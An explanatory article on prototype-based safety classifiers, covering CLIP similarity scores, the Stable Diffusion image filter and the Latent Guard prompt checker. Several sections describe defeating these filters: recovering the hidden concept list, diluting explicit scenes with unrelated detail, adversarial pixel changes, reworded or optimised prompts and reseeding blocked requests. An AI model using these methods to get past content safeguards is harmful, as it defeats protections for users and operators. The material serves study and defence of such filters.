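# Prototype-based safety classifiers for multimodal models: how similarity scores flag sensitive content and how adversarial changes defeat them

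## Embeddings, safety prototypes and risk scores

A prototype-based safety classifier is a program that decides whether an image or text contains sensitive content by comparing it with stored references. Sensitive content can mean nudity, violence, self-harm or anything else the service's operator prohibits. Companies run these classifiers on the prompts and outputs of image generators, on uploads to video platforms, and on the inputs of vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. The filter released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, for instance, compares each picture with 17 stored concepts.

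An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the input into a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, called the input's embedding. The classifier measures how close this embedding is to one or more safety prototypes, which are stored vectors, or fitted groups of vectors, that represent a kind of safe or unsafe content. It uses these measurements to compute a risk score and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. The main alternative is a guard model, a language model or VLM trained to judge whether content is safe, which usually needs much more computation for each decision. Once an embedding exists, comparing it with a prototype takes one multiplication and one addition per entry, and an operator can often add a prototype without retraining the encoder.

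### How CLIP places images and texts in one space

Many of these classifiers use OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how they were trained on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. Both encoders output vectors of the same length, so a program can compare an image with a sentence directly.

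The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of their lengths, so the score depends only on direction. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and opposite vectors score −1. CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, so the numerator alone is the cosine.

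Training works on batches of matching pairs. A batch of $N$ images and $N$ texts allows $N^2$ pairings, of which only $N$ are real; Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768. The training procedure adjusts both encoders so that the cosines of the real pairs rise and those of the false pairs fall. With $x_i$ for the embedding of the $i$-th image and $y_j$ for that of the $j$-th text, the quantity to minimise is

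$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}\to\text{text}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

averaged with a mirror-image term that looks for the right image given a text. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct text among all the texts in the batch. Researchers call this a contrastive loss, because it rewards a match only by contrast with the mismatches around it. The number $\tau$, the temperature, controls how sharply differences count. CLIP's training ended at a temperature of 1/100, and at that value a text with a cosine of 0.28 outweighs a rival at 0.18 by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

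Over hundreds of millions of pairs, the loss stays low only if both encoders place their inputs according to content. A photograph of a dog on a beach must be closer to "a dog on a beach" than to the thousands of other texts in its batch. In the resulting shared embedding space, an image is closer to a text with the same meaning than to an unrelated text. Radford and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They embedded the class names, assigned each photograph to the class whose name had the most similar embedding, and got 76.2% right without using any of the collection's 1.28 million labelled training images. The same procedure can also use the names of harmful categories, which made CLIP attractive for safety filters.

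### Four ways to obtain a safety prototype

The quickest way to make a prototype is to embed a word or phrase. This avoids collecting harmful images, which can be unpleasant and sometimes illegal to keep. But a single word can be ambiguous. Radford and colleagues give the example of "crane", which names both a bird and a machine, and they found that putting the class name in the phrase "A photo of a …" raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 points. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026) used ten phrases, such as "An image with noise", as reference vectors for detecting tampered images. Another phrase separated clean from tampered images poorly, even though it was close in meaning to two that worked, so phrases need to be tested on images.

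An operator who has labelled examples can average them instead. Given $M$ embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_M$ of one kind of content, the prototype is their mean, scaled back to length 1:

$$p=\frac{\bar e}{\|\bar e\|},\qquad \bar e=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}e_j$$

Radford and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 80 different phrases for each ImageNet class, which raised accuracy by 3.5 points over using a single phrase. Image embeddings can be averaged in the same way. Averaging reduces the effect of any one example's quirks, but if a category is varied, its mean may lie between several clusters and close to none of them.

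Storing the individual examples avoids that problem. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, stored 1,500 labelled images and gave each new image the label of the most similar stored one. Each stored image acts as its own prototype, and the operator can add or remove images freely. However, the classifier must make more comparisons, and a single mislabelled example can cause errors on similar images.

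The remaining way is to learn the vector. Training looks for weights $w$ and an offset $b$ that make the score $w\cdot x+b$ high for unsafe embeddings $x$ and low for safe ones, while the encoder stays fixed. Some systems replace this formula with a small neural network. Croce and colleagues describe one such system, the detector that screened the image-text dataset LAION-5B, as a shallow network that takes CLIP embeddings as input and was trained on 240,000 samples.

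Radford and colleagues point out that a text embedding used to score images acts as the weights of a linear classifier, so embedding a phrase provides weights that would otherwise have to be learned from labelled examples. Across their test collections, a classifier trained on the same embeddings needed a median of 5.4 examples per class to match the phrase, with a range from less than one to 184. With full training sets, the learned classifiers outperformed phrases by 10 to 25 points on most collections. Most of these collections contain ordinary objects and scenes, so the figures are only a rough guide for harmful content. They still suggest that phrases are more suitable when an operator has few examples, and learned vectors when it has many.

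### From similarities to a decision

Suppose a classifier holds $K$ unsafe prototypes $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and gives each its own threshold $t_k$. For an input with embedding $x$ it computes the similarities $s_k=\cos(x,p_k)$ and then the margins, meaning score minus threshold. It flags the input if any margin is positive:

$$\text{flag if}\quad \max_k\,(s_k-t_k)>0$$

In an invented example with two prototypes, an image scores 0.18 against the first, which has a threshold of 0.20, and 0.24 against the second, which has a threshold of 0.22. The margins (score minus threshold) are −0.02 and +0.02, and the classifier flags the image because one of them is positive. Separate thresholds are useful because some prototypes match more images than others. A broad concept may score 0.21 against all kinds of holiday photographs, whereas a narrow one reaches 0.21 only when the image contains sensitive content.

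With stored examples $e_1,\dots,e_M$, the usual rule looks up the nearest one:

$$j^*=\arg\max_j\cos(x,e_j),\qquad \text{flag if } e_{j^*}\text{ is unsafe}$$

This rule needs no threshold, but it gives every image the label of the nearest stored example, even if the image is unlike anything in the collection. A service that stores only unsafe examples would therefore label every input unsafe, so it must also require the highest similarity score to exceed a threshold.

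A classifier can also ask whether the input lies closer to unsafe than to safe content. With one unsafe prototype $u$ and one safe prototype $v$, the risk score is a difference:

$$r(x)=\cos(x,u)-\cos(x,v),\qquad \text{flag if } r(x)>t$$

where $t$ is often simply zero. For vectors of length 1 this difference equals $x\cdot(u-v)$, which makes it a linear classifier once more, with $u-v$ as its weights. The advantage of a difference is that anything which raises or lowers both similarities equally drops out. The drawback is that somebody has to say what safe content looks like, and safe content includes almost everything. Some systems replace the single vectors $u$ and $v$ with fitted groups and measure the distance to each group; the comparison has the same form.

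### Why good matches score low

Even a photograph and an accurate description of it can have a CLIP cosine similarity far below 1. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) used CLIP to grade image captions and found cosines from roughly zero to roughly 0.4, with no negative ones. It multiplied every cosine by 2.5 to get a readable grade between 0 and 1.

The cause is the modality gap. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions with CLIP and found that the images and texts occupied separate regions of the space. The centres of the two regions were 0.82 apart, a large distance for embeddings of length 1. Embeddings within each region were close together. Two random photographs had an average cosine of 0.47 in CLIP's image transformer, and two random captions averaged 0.51 in its text transformer. An image will therefore often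 score higher against an unrelated image than against its own caption, so a threshold that suits text prototypes won't work for image prototypes, even with the same encoder.

The training loss does little to close the gap. Adding the same amount to every cosine similarity in a batch leaves the loss unchanged, so training determines how similarities compare with one another but only loosely constrains their overall level. When Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other, the loss went up, though this effect faded at higher temperatures. They also attributed the gap to initialization, because an untrained encoder already confines its outputs to a narrow cone and two encoders start in different cones. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, attributed more of the gap to the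 loss. They trained two initially identical image encoders on altered copies of the same handwritten digits, and at low temperature the two sets of embeddings still separated.

Other researchers suspect insufficient training or biased data, according to the survey in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025), and the question is still open. The same survey notes that trying to narrow the gap after training can make a model perform worse. Mager and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the loss, but their method requires further training of the encoders. Operators who use CLIP unmodified in a safety filter have to accept low cosine similarities and set the threshold for a match by trial and error.

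Builders of image-text datasets also set thresholds by trial when they use this score to discard images whose captions do not fit. *LAION-400M* (2021) describes a dataset whose builders dropped every pair with a cosine below 0.3, a value they picked by looking at examples. Its successor, described in *LAION-5B* (2022), used 0.28 for English texts and 0.26 for other languages. The threshold also depends on the encoder. The builders of a third dataset, DataComp, wanted to keep the best-matching 30% of their pairs. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that this required a cosine threshold of 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with a larger one. The difference of 0.038 is nearly twice the margin that decided the invented case above, so a company that changes its encoder but keeps its old thresholds will in effect be filtering by a different standard.

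### What moving a threshold does

A classifier can fail in two directions. A missed detection is unsafe content that it passes, and over-flagging is safe content that it marks as unsafe. If the risk scores of safe and unsafe inputs overlap, no threshold avoids both. Take five unsafe images with scores of 0.19, 0.21, 0.23, 0.25 and 0.27, and five safe ones with 0.13, 0.15, 0.17, 0.19 and 0.21 (all invented):

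| Threshold | Unsafe images missed | Safe images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.20 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.22 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Raising the threshold can only add misses and remove false flags, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires a better encoder or better prototypes, so that the scores of sensitive and harmless content overlap less.

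Adding another route to a flag has much the same effect as lowering a threshold. Croce and colleagues measured the LAION detector alone and then together with a second detector. Alone it caught 99.6% of unsafe images and correctly passed 98.2% of safe ones. The pair caught 99.8% and passed 89.6%, so that 0.2 points fewer misses cost 8.6 points more over-flagging. (They paired the detectors for the sake of resistance to attack, where the gain was much larger.)

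How much over-flagging a service can tolerate depends on how rare unsafe content is. If one upload in a thousand is unsafe, a million uploads contain 1,000 unsafe items and 999,000 safe ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of the safe items flags 9,990 of them, about ten for every unsafe item. Accuracy measured on a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe images does not reflect this imbalance.

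What counts as a miss also depends on the content policy. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) labelled the same set of images under five different policies. The share labelled unsafe ranged from 0% under the most permissive policy to 59% under the strictest. They criticise classifiers with fixed categories because a new policy means retraining. Prototypes made from phrases or stored examples are easier to replace, though the thresholds need tuning again each time, whereas a learned vector needs new labels and a new fit.

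### Changes made on purpose

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to alter the classifier's decision. For an image $X$, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that $X+\delta$ looks the same to a person but is classified differently. In the invented case above, lowering the second similarity by 0.02 would be enough. Krakover and colleagues found that CLIP embeddings shift measurably even under changes too small for people to notice.

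To make results comparable, researchers fix a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change allowed to any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

A common limit on the attacker's changes is 8/255, or about 0.03. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets the attacker change every value in the image at once, each by up to eight steps. Prompts have no pixels, so studies of attacks on text must define the limit on wording changes in some other way.

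Robust accuracy is the share of perturbed inputs that the classifier still gets right. It depends on which images a study perturbs and which attacks it runs, so both need checking before figures are compared. Some studies perturb only unsafe images to see whether the classifier misses them, while others also perturb safe images to get them flagged, and a classifier can resist one kind of attack but not the other. A stronger attack within the same budget can only lower robust accuracy, so a high figure shows that the tested attacks failed but doesn't rule out that a better one would succeed.

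The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and NIST's Apostol Vassilev divides knowledge into white-box, grey-box and black-box. A white-box attacker knows the whole classifier: encoder, prototypes, thresholds and any learned weights. This is the hardest test for a classifier, and it applies to any filter whose code and weights are public. A grey-box attacker knows only part of the system, typically the encoder. A black-box attacker sees none of the system's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Croce and colleagues consider the grey-box case realistic for prototype-based classifiers, since many services use a public encoder such as CLIP but keep their stored examples private. Such an attacker can compute the embedding of any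 image exactly and has to guess only where the prototypes lie.

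## Stable Diffusion's image filter

Stable Diffusion is an image generator that anyone can download and run. Stability AI, one of the companies behind it, announced it for researchers on 10 August 2022 and released it to the public on 22 August. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) report in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* that the safety filter became available only three days before the public release, which left outside researchers little time to test it. The filter checks only the finished image, not the prompt. Its prototypes are embedded words, and its developers chose the thresholds by hand. This simple design makes several of its failures easy to explain.

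### How the filter decides

The filter's code is public. It is part of Diffusers, a library for running image generators maintained by the company Hugging Face. For each generated image, the program goes through four steps:

1. It adjusts the pixel values to the range that CLIP expects and runs the image through CLIP's image encoder, which outputs an embedding of 768 numbers.
2. It compares this embedding with three vectors, labelled "special care" in the code, each of which has its own threshold. If the image exceeds one of these thresholds, the program adds 0.01 to every score it computes afterwards.
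3. It compares the embedding with 17 concept vectors and subtracts each concept's threshold from the cosine similarity. The 0.01 is added here if step 2 found a match.
4. If any of the 17 resulting margins is positive, it replaces the image with a black one.

In symbols, let $x$ be the image's embedding, $q_1,q_2,q_3$ the special care vectors with thresholds $r_j$, and $p_1,\dots,p_{17}$ the concept vectors with thresholds $t_k$. Then

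$$a=\begin{cases}0.01 & \text{if } \max_j\,(\cos(x,q_j)-r_j)>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{black out if}\quad \max_k\,(\cos(x,p_k)-t_k+a)>0$$

Rando and colleagues later found that the three special care vectors all represent depictions of children. If an image matches one of them, the filter tests it against the 17 concepts more strictly, as if each concept's threshold were 0.01 lower, but the match alone doesn't block the image.

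Take an invented image with a cosine similarity of 0.185 to a concept whose threshold is 0.190. Its margin is −0.005, so it passes. If the same image also scores 0.225 against a special care vector with a threshold of 0.220, the outcome changes:

| Comparison | Cosine | Threshold | Added | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special care vector | 0.225 | 0.220 | 0 | +0.005 |
| Concept, if there had been no match | 0.185 | 0.190 | 0 | −0.005 |
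| Concept, after the match | 0.185 | 0.190 | 0.010 | +0.005 |

The program now blacks out the image. If the image had scored 0.175 against the concept, its margin would have risen only from −0.015 to −0.005, and the image would still have passed.

Two details matter when reimplementing the filter. The code rounds each margin to three decimals before checking whether it is positive, so a margin of 0.0004 becomes zero and the image passes. Bumblebee, a library for the programming language Elixir, offers the same filter but doesn't round, so the two versions can give different results for an image within 0.0005 of a threshold. The pseudocode in Rando and colleagues' appendix also reverses the adjustment for special care vectors, applying the stricter test when none matches. In their main text and in Hugging Face's code, a match makes the filter stricter.

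The 17 thresholds range from 0.18 to 0.22, and nine of them are 0.19. These values are low even for CLIP. English captions in LAION-5B, for example, had to score at least 0.28. The comparison is rough, but the difference may arise because a caption describes a whole scene, while a single word such as "nude" describes one aspect of it and probably matches even a clear example less closely.

### The hidden concept list

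The developers made the 17 concept vectors by embedding words and short phrases with CLIP's text encoder. They published the vectors and thresholds but withheld the words. When Rando and colleagues shared their findings, the developers explained that they had wanted to minimise users' exposure to explicit content. In *Add safety module functionality to readme*, natolambert, a contributor on Hugging Face, gave a different reason in a passage for Stable Diffusion's model card, writing that the concepts were hidden to make it less likely that someone would reverse-engineer the filter.

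By early October 2022, less than two months after the public release, Rando and colleagues had recovered 15 of the 17 hidden concepts exactly. They had the concepts' vectors and the same public text encoder the developers used, so they could embed candidate words and check for identical vectors. Embedding their whole word list took about a minute on one graphics processor.

They compare this to guessing passwords from their hashes, the scrambled forms in which websites store them. A good hash function gives unrelated outputs for similar inputs, so a close guess reveals nothing about the password. But CLIP gives related phrases similar embeddings, so a word that scores high without matching exactly helps identify the phrase that produced the vector. The team found some multi-word concepts this way.

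For the two remaining concepts, the best guesses had cosines of 0.93 and 0.95. Rando and colleagues matched two of the three special care vectors exactly, and their best guess for the third had a cosine of 0.94. After the paper appeared, somebody pointed them to a little-known repository of LAION, the group behind the LAION datasets, which contained the list in plain text. The list confirmed the exact matches and showed that a near match can differ in an important part of its meaning. The guess with a cosine of 0.93 was "naked person", while the original phrase referred specifically to a child. The LAION list has five special care concepts where Stable Diffusion uses three, and the team could not explain the difference.

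All 17 concepts concern nudity or sex, and none covers violence or gore. When Rando and colleagues generated violent images, including images of violence against children, the filter didn't block them. The special care vectors don't help, because they only tighten the test for sexual content. An image of a child being hurt may match a special care vector, which adds 0.01 to all 17 scores, but still be too far from every concept to be flagged. The filter also doesn't block realistic images of real people, which OpenAI prohibited at the time in its image generator, DALL·E.

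Lowering all 17 thresholds might have caught a few violent images by accident, but it would not have turned the filter into a detector of violence, because the filter had no prototypes for violence. The developers would have had to add them and tune their thresholds. A company that built an application on Stable Diffusion could have done the same, but only if it knew that the category was missing, which the documentation did not mention. In the discussion under natolambert's text, a user asked for at least broad hints about what the filter detected besides nudity. Rando and colleagues' results suggest that it detected very little else.

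Keeping the word list secret hindered honest users more than attackers. The vectors and thresholds were public, so anyone with the files had white-box access and could compute any image's margins exactly without knowing what the vectors meant. A company deciding whether the filter suited its product, however, needed the words. Rando and colleagues add that a hidden list could be used for censorship, because nobody can easily see which topics it blocks. They accept that sparing users a list of explicit words is a valid aim but consider the disadvantages greater. A developer could largely achieve that aim by describing the covered categories in general terms and putting the exact words in a separate file.

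### Harmless images that the filter blocked

Rando and colleagues also found over-flagging. The filter blocked 8 of 15 harmless images they generated of one public figure in a swimsuit. It blocked none when they replaced this person with either of two other public figures, or with an unnamed man or woman. With only 15 images, the true rate for the first person could be anywhere between about 27% and 79%, and the researchers didn't claim their evaluation was exhaustive. Still, the gap between 8 blocked images and none is unlikely to be due to chance if they generated a similar number for each substitute.

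The matched concepts may explain why these images were blocked. All the blocked images that the paper reproduces exceeded the threshold for "nsfw" (not safe for work), and some were also close to "uncensored" and "18+". People attach these words to images as labels, but the words do not name anything visible in them. In CLIP's training data, they may well have accompanied political jokes and other material unrelated to nudity. A prototype made from such a word can therefore reflect a person's reputation as well as the intended content. Rando and colleagues describe this as a fairness problem because the filter blocks images of some people more often than others for reasons unrelated to the content policy.

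The filter also misjudged abstract images. Two that a Twitter user shared each matched a special care vector and at least one sexual concept. In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis describes a similar experience from 2022, when she wanted a picture of dolphins for a blog post about embeddings and received a black square.

She could not find out which concept the dolphins had matched, because the program computes a margin for each of the 17 concepts but returns only the image and a yes or no. The user also sees a warning that the image may contain unsuitable content, with advice to try another prompt or another seed, the number that fixes the randomness in generating an image. A new seed produces a different image with slightly different scores, so a request that narrowly failed will often succeed on a later attempt, whether it is harmless or should have been blocked.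 To make the filter's decisions easier to examine, Rando and colleagues published a tool that accepts any image and displays the concepts it matches.

None of these examples gives an error rate, and the developers published none. The *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*, from CompVis, the LMU Munich research group that shared the filter, has headings for training data, testing data and results, but in June 2026 the only text under each was still "More information needed". Other researchers have since measured the filter's accuracy and its resistance to small image changes, as the section on UnsafeBench describes.

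### Dilution

The filter was built to detect only sexual content, but it missed images in which that content was a minor element. Rando and colleagues found that adding unrelated detail to a scene lowered the chance of a block. With one such prompt, about half of the resulting explicit images passed. This attack requires no knowledge of the filter's concepts, thresholds or even its encoder. A perturbation budget doesn't apply either, because the attacker changes the prompt rather than the pixels of a finished image.

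The effect follows from the way an encoder compresses a whole image into a single vector. Suppose that $u$ is the direction of the sensitive content and $v$ the direction of everything else in the image, that both have length 1, and that they are perpendicular, so that $u\cdot v=0$. Let the image's embedding be a mix of the two in which the sensitive content has weight $w$, scaled back to length 1:

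$$x=\frac{w\,u+(1-w)\,v}{\|w\,u+(1-w)\,v\|}$$

To find the cosine with $u$, multiply $x$ by $u$. In the numerator, $u\cdot u=1$ leaves $w$, and the second term vanishes because $v\cdot u=0$. The squared length in the denominator is $w^2+(1-w)^2$, again because the cross term is zero. This gives

$$\cos(x,u)=\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+(1-w)^2}}$$

The cosine is 0.71 at $w=0.5$, 0.24 at $w=0.2$, and 0.11 at $w=0.1$. A filter with a threshold of 0.20 would miss the content once its weight $w$ fell below about 0.17.

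This formula is an idealisation, because the embedding of a real image isn't a weighted sum of the embeddings of its parts. Nor is $w$ the share of the image's area, since CLIP may give a person in the foreground far more weight than an equally large patch of sky. The formula also assumes that an image containing only sensitive content would score 1 against the prototype, which the modality gap rules out when the prototype is a text.

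A second calculation can allow for the gap. Say that a fully explicit image scores 0.26 against the concept's text, and that an unrelated scene scores 0.14 (both numbers are invented). Let the cosine between these two images be 0.47, the average that Liang and colleagues measured for random photographs. Mixing their embeddings in the same way gives the right-hand column:

| Weight of the sensitive content | Cosine, perpendicular directions | Cosine, allowing for the modality gap |
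|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

With the most common threshold of 0.19, the filter would now miss the content once its weight fell below about 0.25. The scores are also much closer together. Reducing the weight from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers the cosine by only 0.05, but that is enough to turn a flag into a miss. The extra 0.01 for special care would lower the weight cut-off only from about 0.25 to about 0.20. Rando and colleagues expected, but did not test, that images showing children would also be open to dilution. Dilution could affect these images twice, since extra detail can move an image away from both the special care vectors and the 17 concepts.

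Lowering the thresholds would catch more sensitive images but also block more harmless ones. To catch the image with weight 0.1 in the example, the threshold would have to be below 0.16, and a scene with no sensitive content already scores 0.14. The scores of ordinary images vary by more than 0.02, so the filter would black out many of them. The developers knew about this trade-off. They wrote in a code comment that users who want a stronger filter can raise the adjustment, which starts at zero, but that the filter will then block more harmless images.

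Rando and colleagues propose three other remedies. The operator could cut the image into parts and check each one, an approach also discussed in the section on Risk Awareness Injection. Retraining CLIP could give explicit content more influence on the embedding, but it requires labelled explicit images. The operator could also check the prompt before generating an image, as OpenAI already did for DALL·E. A prompt filter would make it harder to get explicit images by rewording a request, but it wouldn't check the generated image.

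### The filter since 2022

The filter remained in Hugging Face's Diffusers library after the criticism. In July 2025, *Text-to-image*, a page of the library's documentation, still listed it as a component of the standard Stable Diffusion pipeline, which requires a safety checker by default. The page describes a module that estimates whether images "could be considered offensive or harmful", a much broader category than the 17 sexual concepts of 2022 can cover. The filter has probably remained in the library since then. The notes for version 0.42.0, published on 23 October 2026 and included in Releasebot's *diffusers Updates & Release Notes* (2026), mention no removal of the filter. They list a change to the tests for Stable Diffusion, so the library evidently still supports the model.

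The filter is part of the library, but it isn't necessarily active wherever people use the model. Stable Diffusion runs on the user's own computer, so the user can switch the filter off or run the model with other software, such as Bumblebee, where the filter is optional. The filter is best understood as protection against unwanted results for people who are content to leave it on, since someone who sets out to make explicit images can avoid it without having to defeat it.

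Because of this weakness, many later methods change the generator instead of filtering its output. Rando and colleagues argued in 2022 that removing sensitive images from the training data would probably prevent more misuse than any output filter, and the developers of Stable Diffusion 2 filtered sexual content from its training data. A user can't undo this by deleting a few lines of code, although further training on explicit images could restore the model's ability to generate them.

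Another approach steers the generator away from unsafe content as it produces the image. Diffusers includes a version of Stable Diffusion that does this. Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* now marks it as deprecated. It still works, but the maintainers no longer test it or accept changes.

Researchers are also trying to erase concepts from trained generators. In *Erasing Thousands of Concepts*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to erase thousands at once. The 2022 filter used one vector for each word or phrase. Seo and colleagues instead place the word in up to 2,582 sentence templates, collect the resulting embeddings from the text encoder, and fit a distribution to them. Each concept then occupies a region of the embedding space, which allows for the different ways people might refer to it.

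These published methods don't show which safeguards commercial image services use. Rando and colleagues noted in 2022 that OpenAI had described DALL·E's filter in general terms without naming the concepts it blocked. A company that runs its generator on its own servers can combine several safeguards and keep users from removing any of them. It can also save computation by refusing unsafe prompts before generating an image, if it can recognise them.

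## Latent Guard: checking prompts before an image is made

Some image services screen prompts with a list of forbidden words. This takes almost no computation, but it misses any prompt that describes a forbidden scene in other words. A large language model can recognise rewording, but it needs much more computation per prompt. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system between these two. The system keeps a list of banned concepts that the operator can edit, and compares each concept with the prompt in an embedding space, so a prompt can match a concept without containing the word.

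### A separate comparison for each concept

An image generator already runs every prompt through a text encoder, and Latent Guard reuses the output. In the main tests the encoder was CLIP's, which Stable Diffusion 1.5 also uses. It produces one vector for each token, meaning a word or part of a word. A single embedding for the whole prompt compresses all of these, so harmless words can outweigh one harmful word, much as a busy scene dilutes sensitive content in an image. Latent Guard adds a small trainable layer that weighs the tokens by their relevance to one concept at a time:

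1. The encoder turns the concept $c$ and the prompt $p$ into token vectors.
2. The layer compares each token of the concept with each token of the prompt and converts the results into weights that add up to 1.
3. It adds up the prompt's token vectors using these weights. The result, $h_{p,c}$, is the prompt's embedding for that concept.
4. It maps the concept to an embedding $h_c$ and computes the cosine similarity of the two.

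Steps 2 and 3 are an operation called cross-attention:

$$A=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad h=AV$$

The matrix $Q$ comes from the concept's tokens, while $K$ and $V$ come from the prompt's tokens. Softmax is the function that makes the weights positive and lets them add up to 1. The layer does this 16 times in parallel, with vectors of length $d=128$, and combines the results into $h_{p,c}$. The system then blocks the prompt if any concept is too close:

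$$\text{flag if}\quad \max_c\,\cos(h_c,h_{p,c})>t$$

If the concept is "murder" and the prompt is "a man gets murdered", equal weighting would give "murdered" a weight of 0.25, and the idealised dilution formula from the previous section would give a cosine of 0.32. If the layer gives "murdered" a weight of 0.7, the cosine rises to 0.92. These numbers only illustrate the effect, because the real layer also transforms the vectors.

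Stable Diffusion's filter embeds an image once and compares the result with all 17 concepts. Latent Guard has to compute a new prompt embedding for every concept, but the layer that does this has only 1.3 million parameters, compared with the encoder's 63 million. Liu and colleagues measured about one millisecond per prompt for 578 concepts and at most 35 milliseconds for 3,000, while generating an image takes seconds.

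### Training on pairs of prompts

Liu and colleagues found no public dataset that linked unsafe prompts to the concepts in them, so they built one, CoPro, with 723 concepts and 226,104 prompts. A language model wrote unsafe prompts containing each concept, then wrote a safe version of each prompt that kept as much of the scene as possible. In the paper's example, "a man gets murdered" becomes "a man gets kissed". They trained the layer on 578 of the concepts and kept the other 145 for testing.

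The training loss rewards the layer for placing a concept close to an unsafe prompt that contains it and far from other prompts. With one matching prompt per concept, it has the same form as CLIP's contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(h_c^b\cdot h_u^b/\tau)}{\exp(h_c^b\cdot h_u^b/\tau)+\sum_{n\in N_b}\exp(h_c^b\cdot n/\tau)}$$

Here $h_c^b$ is the embedding of the $b$-th concept in the batch, and $h_u^b$ is the embedding of its unsafe prompt. The set $N_b$ contains the embeddings of every other prompt in the batch, including that prompt's safe counterpart. With batches of 64, $N_b$ covers 63 unsafe and 64 safe prompts. No concept appears twice in a batch, because the loss would then push a concept away from a prompt that contains it. The encoder stays fixed, and training the new layer took about 30 minutes on one graphics card.

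Training on the safe counterparts was essential for catching synonyms. Because "murdered" and "kissed" are the only words that differ, the layer has to give weight to them to tell the prompts apart. Liu and colleagues retrained the layer without safe prompts and compared the AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt gets a higher risk score than a random safe one (0.5 is chance). It fell from 0.985 to 0.922 for prompts that name a concept, and from 0.914 to 0.607 for prompts that use a synonym. Without the safe prompts, the layer had apparently learned to recognise little beyond the concept's own word.

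### Changing the list without retraining

To ban a new concept, the operator runs its name through the encoder and the trained layer and stores the resulting vector. Deleting the vector lifts the ban. Neither step requires retraining, because the layer takes the concept as an input and has learned a general way to compare concepts with prompts.

The 145 reserved concepts test this claim. On prompts that name them, the AUC was 0.944, not far below the 0.985 for concepts seen in training. Variety in the training concepts helps, since the AUC for new concepts fell to 0.884 when the researchers trained on only 75 concepts.

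The operator still has to think of the right concepts. On Unsafe Diffusion, an existing collection of prompts, accuracy was 79.4% with the full concept list, 60.0% with a random half of it and 54.8% with a tenth. According to the supplement to *Latent Guard*, a list can hardly include every unsafe concept, and it is up to operators to adapt theirs.

### Named, reworded and altered concepts

Liu and colleagues tested three kinds of unsafe prompt, each mixed with safe ones. The first names a listed concept, the second replaces the name with a synonym, and the third replaces it with text optimised to have the same effect on the encoder. The comparison includes a word list, plain CLIP similarity, BERTScore (a similarity measure from another text encoder) and a 7-billion-parameter language model that classified each prompt directly as safe or unsafe. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy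 for the 578 training concepts, then for the 145 new ones. Guessing would give about 50.

| Method | Concept named | Concept reworded | Concept altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 80.5 / 89.5 | 54.9 / 48.2 | 58.7 / 49.4 |
| CLIP similarity | 62.8 / 67.2 | 55.7 / 57.2 | 50.4 / 53.3 |
| BERTScore | 63.2 / 73.9 | 54.9 / 59.4 | 50.9 / 51.2 |
| Language model | 74.7 / 74.6 | 76.4 / 75.7 | 86.7 / 86.2 |
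| Latent Guard | 86.8 / 86.7 | 82.8 / 82.4 | 82.9 / 81.9 |

The word list worked well when the prompt named the concept. Its errors on these prompts were probably mostly false alarms, since nearly every unsafe prompt contained a listed word. The list matched strings of letters, so a ban on "kill" would also block "skill". When the prompt didn't contain the word, the list did about as well as guessing, while Latent Guard lost only about four points.

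The language model beat Latent Guard on altered prompts, but it took 0.383 seconds per prompt. It did better on altered prompts than on plain ones, possibly because strange-looking text made it more likely to flag a prompt.

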